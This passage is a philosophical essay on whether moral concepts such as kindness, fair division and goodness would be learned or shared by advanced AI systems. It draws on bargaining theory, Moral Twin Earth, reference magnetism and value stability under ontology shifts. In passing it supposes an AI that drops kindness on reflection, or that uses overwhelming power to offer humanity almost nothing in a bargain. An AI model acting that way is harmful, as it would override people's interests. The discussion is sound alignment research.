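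Soares also suspects that empathy depends on a peculiarity of the human brain. People plausibly model other people with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can set off something like pain. In an AI system, several separate mechanisms might serve the functions that pain serves in us, and its models of people might have little in common with its model of itself. It could then predict our pain accurately without being moved by it. Soares gives this as an example of how much depends on a mind's design, and doesn't claim to have proved that AI systems will lack empathy.

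His last argument, like his objection to Turner's diamond plan, is that nobody can predict which values will survive reflection. A system might be kind to a person in front of its camera but ruthless when it reasons about strategy in the abstract. If it noticed the conflict, it could extend its kindness to distant people, or decide that kindness was only a crude form of strategy and remove it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a related essay, warns that a future shaped by an AI system wouldn't be very good if goodness were among its objectives only in the way that spreading our genes is among ours, since people want children but also use contraception.

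A comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* explains human niceness with ideas from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Genes spread locally, so an animal's neighbours tend to share its strategy. Suppose that helping costs the helper c and gives a neighbour b, and that a helper's neighbour is more likely to be a helper than anyone else's neighbour is, by a probability r. Helpers then do better on average than non-helpers when

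r · b > c

If an act of help takes one unit from the helper and gives three to the recipient, helping spreads when their genetic relatedness, r, is above one third. Our ancestors also met the same individuals repeatedly, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms. The commenter doubts that these reasons for kindness carry over to a powerful AI system, because it would have little reason to treat its choices as correlated with ours.

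Most commenters on *Niceness is unnatural* accept that human kindness has a particular history but deny that developers would have to repeat it. Steven Byrnes agreed that an evolution-like search would be a bad way to produce kind AI systems, and pointed out that neither Wentworth's alignment by default nor Turner's work on shards relies on one. He thinks innate drives lead most people to develop kindness during their lifetimes, and is trying to identify those drives. He wouldn't copy them exactly, because they may depend on having a human body and growing up in a human family, but engineers who understood them could adapt them.

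Another reader, who had reviewed most of the work on shards, argued that our ancestral environment matters only through the minds it produced. If empathy requires a system to model others with the same circuits it uses for itself, then builders know one feature to include. This reader answered the argument about reflection much as Turner had, saying that a system that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will try to keep that value. The risk of losing it is greatest earlier, when the system has begun to act kindly but doesn't yet endorse its kindness.

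These replies are reasonable, but they treat kindness as something to engineer. If builders have to reproduce a special feature of human minds to get kindness, it isn't a concept that all capable learners will adopt, whatever their design. Wentworth thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural abstractions than "human values" as a whole, though he wasn't very confident. He agreed with Soares that they might be natural only in environments made up mainly of human minds.

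A mind can also learn a concept that it would never have invented. One commenter compared human values to the shape of the human body. Most civilisations would think of a sphere, but few aliens would arrive at our exact shape unless they met us. Any that dealt with us regularly would soon have a compact way to represent it. Soares gives good reasons to doubt that kindness is like the sphere, and so to doubt that it will develop by itself in a suitable environment. But his reasons hardly count against a system learning the concept from us, and the commenter thought this might be enough for Wentworth's plan of redirecting a system's search.

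Another proposal in the same discussion was to give a system the simpler goal of increasing people's ability to achieve whatever goals they have. The system wouldn't need to represent those goals or share our kindness. A critic replied that the easiest way to make someone more capable might be to change them so much that their present values disappeared. The proposer answered that it would be easier for the system to improve itself and act on the person's behalf. The critic agreed that "empower this person" might be an easier goal to give a system than "do what this person truly wants", but still saw a risk that the person's values would change, because the goal of empowering someone gives the system no reason to preserve their values.

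### Fairness, promises and boundaries

Some moral concepts depend more on a mind's need to deal with others than on its feelings about them. Two agents that want the same resource can both gain by agreeing to divide it, so they need a way to choose a division. An agent that has to act before its partner does needs some assurance that the partner will do its part, which a promise can provide. Boundaries settle who controls what, so that agents living side by side avoid constant conflict. Almost any agents that interact would face these problems, with or without compassion, so we have more reason to expect them to develop a concept of fair division than to develop kindness.

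But two agents can use their concepts of fairness for the same purpose and still disagree about what is fair. Suppose that Ana and Ben share a computer for 24 hours. Ana needs 12 hours to finish her work and has no use for more, while Ben could use all 24. We can score each of them by the fraction of their work that gets done. If they can't agree, neither may use the computer and both score 0. With Ana's score first, the possible results fill the area with corners at

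(0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1)

As long as no time is wasted, a score of x for Ana leaves Ben with 1 − x/2.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the result with the largest product of their gains. Here the product is

x · (1 − x/2)

which rises all the way to x = 1. Nash's solution is therefore (1, 0.5), and Ana and Ben get 12 hours each. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed instead that each bargainer should get the same fraction of the best result they could hope for. Ana and Ben could each hope for a score of 1, so their scores should be equal. Setting x = 1 − x/2 gives (2/3, 2/3), which means 8 hours for Ana and 16 for Ben.

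Both rules are plausible accounts of fairness. Neither wastes time, both treat people in identical positions identically, and neither result changes if we measure Ana's gains in different units. To see how they differ, suppose that Ana had at first expected to need all 24 hours. She and Ben would have been in identical positions, and both rules would have given them 12 hours each. Then she discovers that she needs only 12. Nash's rule still gives them 12 hours each, because the discovery only removes options that nobody was going to choose. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule changes the split, because the most Ana could hope for is now 12 hours' use, while Ben could still hope for 24.

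Being more intelligent wouldn't help Ana and Ben choose a principle, since both could understand the mathematics perfectly and still disagree. If Ana insists on Nash's rule and Ben on the other, they claim 28 hours between them. They fail to agree and both get nothing, although each asked only for a fair share.

The division each rule produces also depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose Ben could take the computer by force but would lose half the day in the struggle. His fallback is then a score of 0.5, while Ana's is still 0, and both rules give Ana 6 hours and Ben 18. If Ben could take the computer at no cost, both would give Ana nothing. A superintelligence might be in Ben's position relative to humanity, and it could have an excellent concept of a fair bargain while offering us almost nothing.

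Many people would object that Ben's threat shouldn't count, but to rule it out, we need to know what Ben is entitled to do, which is a question about boundaries. Agents that all respect boundaries can still draw them in different places. For example, they may disagree about whether persuading someone with arguments chosen to suit their weaknesses crosses the boundary of that person's mind. Similarly, two communities could both depend on promises, but only one might hold people to promises made under threat. If developers found a concept of fairness inside an AI system, they would have to test it on cases like Ana's, where reasonable versions of the concept lead to different conclusions.

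### What "good" refers to

Philosophers have debated the related question of what makes two communities' moral words refer to the same thing. People used the word "water" for H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O was the stuff in their rivers and cups that led them to use the word. Richard Boyd argued in the 1980s that moral words work in much the same way, with "good" referring to the natural property that regulates people's use of the word. He thought this property was a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship and health. On this account, people can have many false beliefs about what is good and still be talking about it.

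If Boyd is right that moral goodness is a cluster of properties, it is a promising candidate for a natural abstraction. The parts of the cluster would help to predict one another, and a system could discover it by studying people, much as chemists discovered the composition of water.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts an earlier one by Hilary Putnam, about a planet whose rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. The inhabitants correctly call this liquid "water", because their word refers to it. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and whom to blame, but a different natural property regulates their use. For example, the effects of actions on welfare might regulate our use of "right", while conformity to certain duties regulates theirs. We might then say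 that it is right to lie to save a life, while they say that it isn't. On Boyd's theory, the two groups would be talking about different things and wouldn't disagree. Levy explains in *Moore on Twin Earth* that Horgan and Timmons think it is intuitively clear that the two groups do disagree. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue that realists end up as relativists once they treat moral words like the scientific names of natural kinds.

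An AI system could be in the twins' position. If raters' approval regulated its use of "good", then on a simple version of Boyd's theory, its statements about goodness could all be true in its own sense of the word, and it could pursue what it called good without pursuing what we call good. If Horgan and Timmons are right, we and the system would have a real moral disagreement, but finding the property that regulates each side's use of "good" wouldn't settle it.

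Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that Boyd's theory was never open to the objection, because in that theory only the causal links through which people gain knowledge of a thing fix reference to it. A property could therefore influence how a community uses "good" without being what the word refers to. This condition makes reference harder to establish and convergence harder to check. Developers would have to show that a system's use of "good" helps it learn about goodness, which would require some independent grasp of what goodness is.

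The comparison with water has another weakness. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1997) points out that we let chemists tell us what water is but don't think scientists should tell us what is good. We revise our views of goodness when our moral theory changes, and science matters only where that theory makes it relevant. He suggests that moral words refer to kinds that matter for deciding how to act, which may not be the kinds that matter for explaining events. Natural abstractions are useful for prediction, but if Sayre-McCord is right, a system could have every concept it needs to predict the world and still lack one that picks out what is good.

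*Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a short essay on the debate, argues that careful reasoning alone is not enough to make all possible agents agree on morality. Several moral views are consistent, so agents who start in different places could each end with a different one. Requiring the agents to begin with sensible moral views would mean choosing the answer in advance.

### Privileged referents and rival concepts

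Reference magnetism is an attempt to explain how communities with different habits could still refer to the same thing. David Lewis noted that use alone leaves a word with far too many possible meanings. For example, every emerald that anyone has called green also fits the description "green if someone examines it before 2100, and otherwise blue". Lewis proposed that some properties are more natural than others, in that they reflect real similarities between things. On his account, a word refers to whichever candidate best combines naturalness with fit to how people use the word.

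Mark van Roojen applied this idea to ethics in 2006, and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson developed it further in 2016. Suppose the twins' use of "wrong" fits property B in 95 per cent of cases and property A in 90 per cent. If A is much more natural, "wrong" can refer to A in their language as well as in ours. The twins would then disagree with us about the same subject, and would be mistaken where they follow B rather than A. Dunaway and McPherson's account also explains why colour words seem to behave differently. If another community drew the line between red and orange in a slightly different place, we would say their word had a slightly different meaning. No boundary between the two colours is more natural than the others, so the word's meaning depends on how each community uses it.

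This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the two ideas may privilege different properties. A system that predicts human societies would benefit from a concept like "behaviour that the group punishes". That concept fits much ordinary use of "wrong" and might be more useful for prediction than wrongness itself. If usefulness for prediction made a property privileged, "wrong" could refer to whatever people punish, which can include hiding a refugee. To avoid this, a defender has to say that moral properties are privileged in some other way, which is harder to establish than a concept's predictive value.

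Even if magnetism worked, it would only ensure that everyone was talking about the same thing. The twins refer to A but still act on their belief that B is wrong. A system in their position would be mistaken about ethics by its own standards, but it could still harm people.

Matti Eklund points out that another community could have rival normative concepts. Imagine people who use "right*" exactly as we use "right", to settle what to do, but whose word truly applies to different actions. Many realists believe that reality favours some ways of acting, and they need to explain why it favours ours. It isn't enough to say that our actions are right, because the other community can reply that theirs are right*. Eklund's preferred solution is that a normative concept's role determines what it refers to. Any two concepts used to settle what to do would then pick out the same actions, so convergence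 on the role would be enough. The bargaining example suggests that such a theory would have a lot to explain, because two rules both fit the role of choosing a fair division.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) asks what someone should do if they know all the facts in both sets of concepts. Ana and Ben can agree that 12 hours for Ana is fair by one rule and 8 hours is fair by the other, which leaves them no facts to dispute, but they still have to decide how long she gets. According to the comments, this problem doesn't depend on how words get their meanings. So a perfect translation between a system's moral concepts and ours would show what each side meant, but not which concepts the system should act on.

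### Whether moral concepts have a shape

A concept is easier to share if its instances have something in common. Someone can be cruel by kicking a dog, by correcting the spelling in a love letter and sending it back, or by praising one child in front of another. John McDowell suggested in 1981 that there may be no way to group such cases together without the moral outlook itself. If so, someone who lacked that outlook could memorise a long list of cruel acts and still not know whether a new act was cruel.

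Philosophers call this the *shapelessness* thesis. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* defines it as a claim about what is possible in principle. It would be false if cruel acts shared a non-moral pattern, even one too complicated for anyone to describe. The thesis matters most for *thick* concepts such as "cruel" and "generous", which seem to both describe and evaluate. Roberts's *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) argues that anyone who thinks such concepts can't be reduced to simpler parts has to accept the thesis.

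If the thesis is true, a learner that sorted actions only by their physical or psychological features would never form the concept "cruel". It would need to share our outlook or learn to imitate it.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reject shapelessness. They argue that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so the examples must have some pattern in common. They also describe how our moral judgement of an act changes as we learn more non-moral facts about it. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. We then hear that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decide it was right. If we later learn that it also caused many more deaths, we return to our first verdict.

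They also appeal to the principle that whether a word applies to something depends on what that thing is like. If cruel acts had nothing in common, it would be hard to see how their features could make the word "cruel" apply to them. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this argument.

The argument from learning is strong, but the pattern it establishes may lie partly in the learners. Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many patterns, and people may extend the examples in the same way because they react in the same way. For example, rotten meat, a hair in the soup and a stranger's used toothbrush all disgust people but have little in common chemically. An alien who felt no disgust could still learn to predict what would disgust us by studying our reactions. Similarly, "what these people would recognise as cruel"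 is a fact about physical creatures that a system could compute without caring about cruelty. The system would then be able to translate our concept without converging on it independently, and "cruel" would be a reflective concept, like corrigibility.

Väyrynen thinks that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't special to moral concepts. The physical states that cause pain in different creatures may have nothing physical in common, but "pain" is still useful for explaining what those creatures do. So a concept can be shapeless in physical terms and still be natural in psychological terms. "Cruel" may also be somewhat natural, because cruelty helps explain fear and resentment. "Morally wrong" is a weaker candidate, because many wrongs go unnoticed and leave no typical trace. Väyrynen adds that nobody has given a direct argument for shapelessness. The strongest claim he has seen anyone explicitly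 defend is that it may be true for all we know.

### Values restated in a better ontology

Richard Ngo (2022), in *Science-informed normativity*, suggests making the dispute over moral realism less abstract by asking what happens to people's values as they restate them in better ontologies, rather than whether moral facts exist. Realism gains support if very different values end up close together, and anti-realism gains support if similar values end up far apart. Many outcomes in between are possible.

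One of his examples involves an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. This changes little for the utilitarian, but the egoist no longer has a single future self to care about. She now has a reason to care somewhat about people who are partly her, so her disagreement with the utilitarian shrinks but doesn't disappear.

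His other example shows the opposite. Two people refuse to coerce others. Later they come to see a mind as a collection of parts that want different things, such as success at work and a clear conscience. One decides that using guilt to force herself to do something is also coercion, and tries to stop. The other still applies the rule only to other people. They began with nearly the same value, but their values diverged because they came to understand the mind better.

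Ngo acknowledges that this depends on restating values in a reasonable way. Otherwise someone could carry on as if the old ontology were true, and values would never converge. Standards of reasonableness may change too, since they use concepts such as "belief" and "preference" that a better theory of minds might replace. He is more hopeful about convergence in ideas of rationality than in moral values, because mathematical results in fields such as decision theory increasingly limit what counts as rational, though he doesn't expect a complete account of rationality.

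He was particularly impressed by *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everything that runs the same decision procedure. A selfish agent that reasons this way may cooperate with others like it, and so behave more like an altruist. This would be a surprising route from rationality to something like morality, but it offers people less protection from a superintelligence whose way of deciding has little in common with ours. The comment based on Skyrms's work expressed the same doubt about evolution.

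Ngo thinks that some values also become harder to keep as the world gets bigger. Suppose two people care only about wealth, but one discounts the future more heavily and her fortune grows one percentage point a year more slowly. By a rough calculation, the other person is 2.7 times as rich after a century, which she might not mind. After a thousand years the other is about 21,000 times as rich, and her preference for the present looks much less reasonable. But the gap gives her no reason to change if she really cares less about later years. The argument works only because Ngo stipulated that both want wealth.

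*Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* (2022), another essay by Ngo, is more pessimistic. He argues that human values began as rough rules for satisfying innate drives, and that such rules tend to use messy concepts. For example, someone may disapprove of betting and then realise that every choice under uncertainty is a kind of bet. A reader objected that buying groceries is still quite different from gambling, since the risk is much lower. This is a good objection, because "gambling" can remain a useful concept for describing how people live even if it has no special place in probability theory, just as "tree" remained useful after biologists discovered cells.

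Thane Ruthenis, who had argued that a capable system would protect its goals, denied that an ontology shift harms values. In his example, a child who comes home expecting a cake and finds none doesn't stop valuing cake. He suggested that a person's real values might be defined as those that survive such shifts. Others replied that some values depend on something that may turn out not to exist. A believer may think that things are good only because God wants them, and a robot that values only conscious pleasure might discover that nothing in its universe is conscious. Ruthenis answered that the robot would still have the same values, and its universe would be worthless by them. That answer is consistent, but it doesn't help developers, who need to know in advance whether their chosen goal will still apply to anything.

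Reflection might also replace several values with one. *Value systematization* describes how simpler values that generalise better can replace the original ones, and compares this to how neural networks can move from memorised answers to a general rule. A system that started with kindness, honesty and respect for promises might come to see all three as ways of increasing welfare. Its new goal could be more natural than the old ones, because a single simple concept is easier for different minds to share. But this goal would permit a kind lie or a broken promise whenever that increased welfare, and people who valued honesty for its own sake would have lost something.

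Agreement among people today can hide such differences. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that people with very different worldviews support health, wealth and autonomy. It still expects only limited moral convergence, partly because these goods are useful for so many different aims. For example, someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences can both vote for better hospitals.

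Happiness was one of the concepts that Ngo doubted would survive. He suggested that it might not make much sense to someone with a complete understanding of minds. A reader replied that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is a useful part of any model of human beings at a certain level of description. Future decision-makers who switched to models without it would be ignoring the reader's wishes about how to interpret his preferences. On this view, a goal needs to specify both the concept and the kind of model in which a system interprets it. For happiness, that would be a model of people with moods and feelings, even if the system could predict people better by modelling individual neurons.
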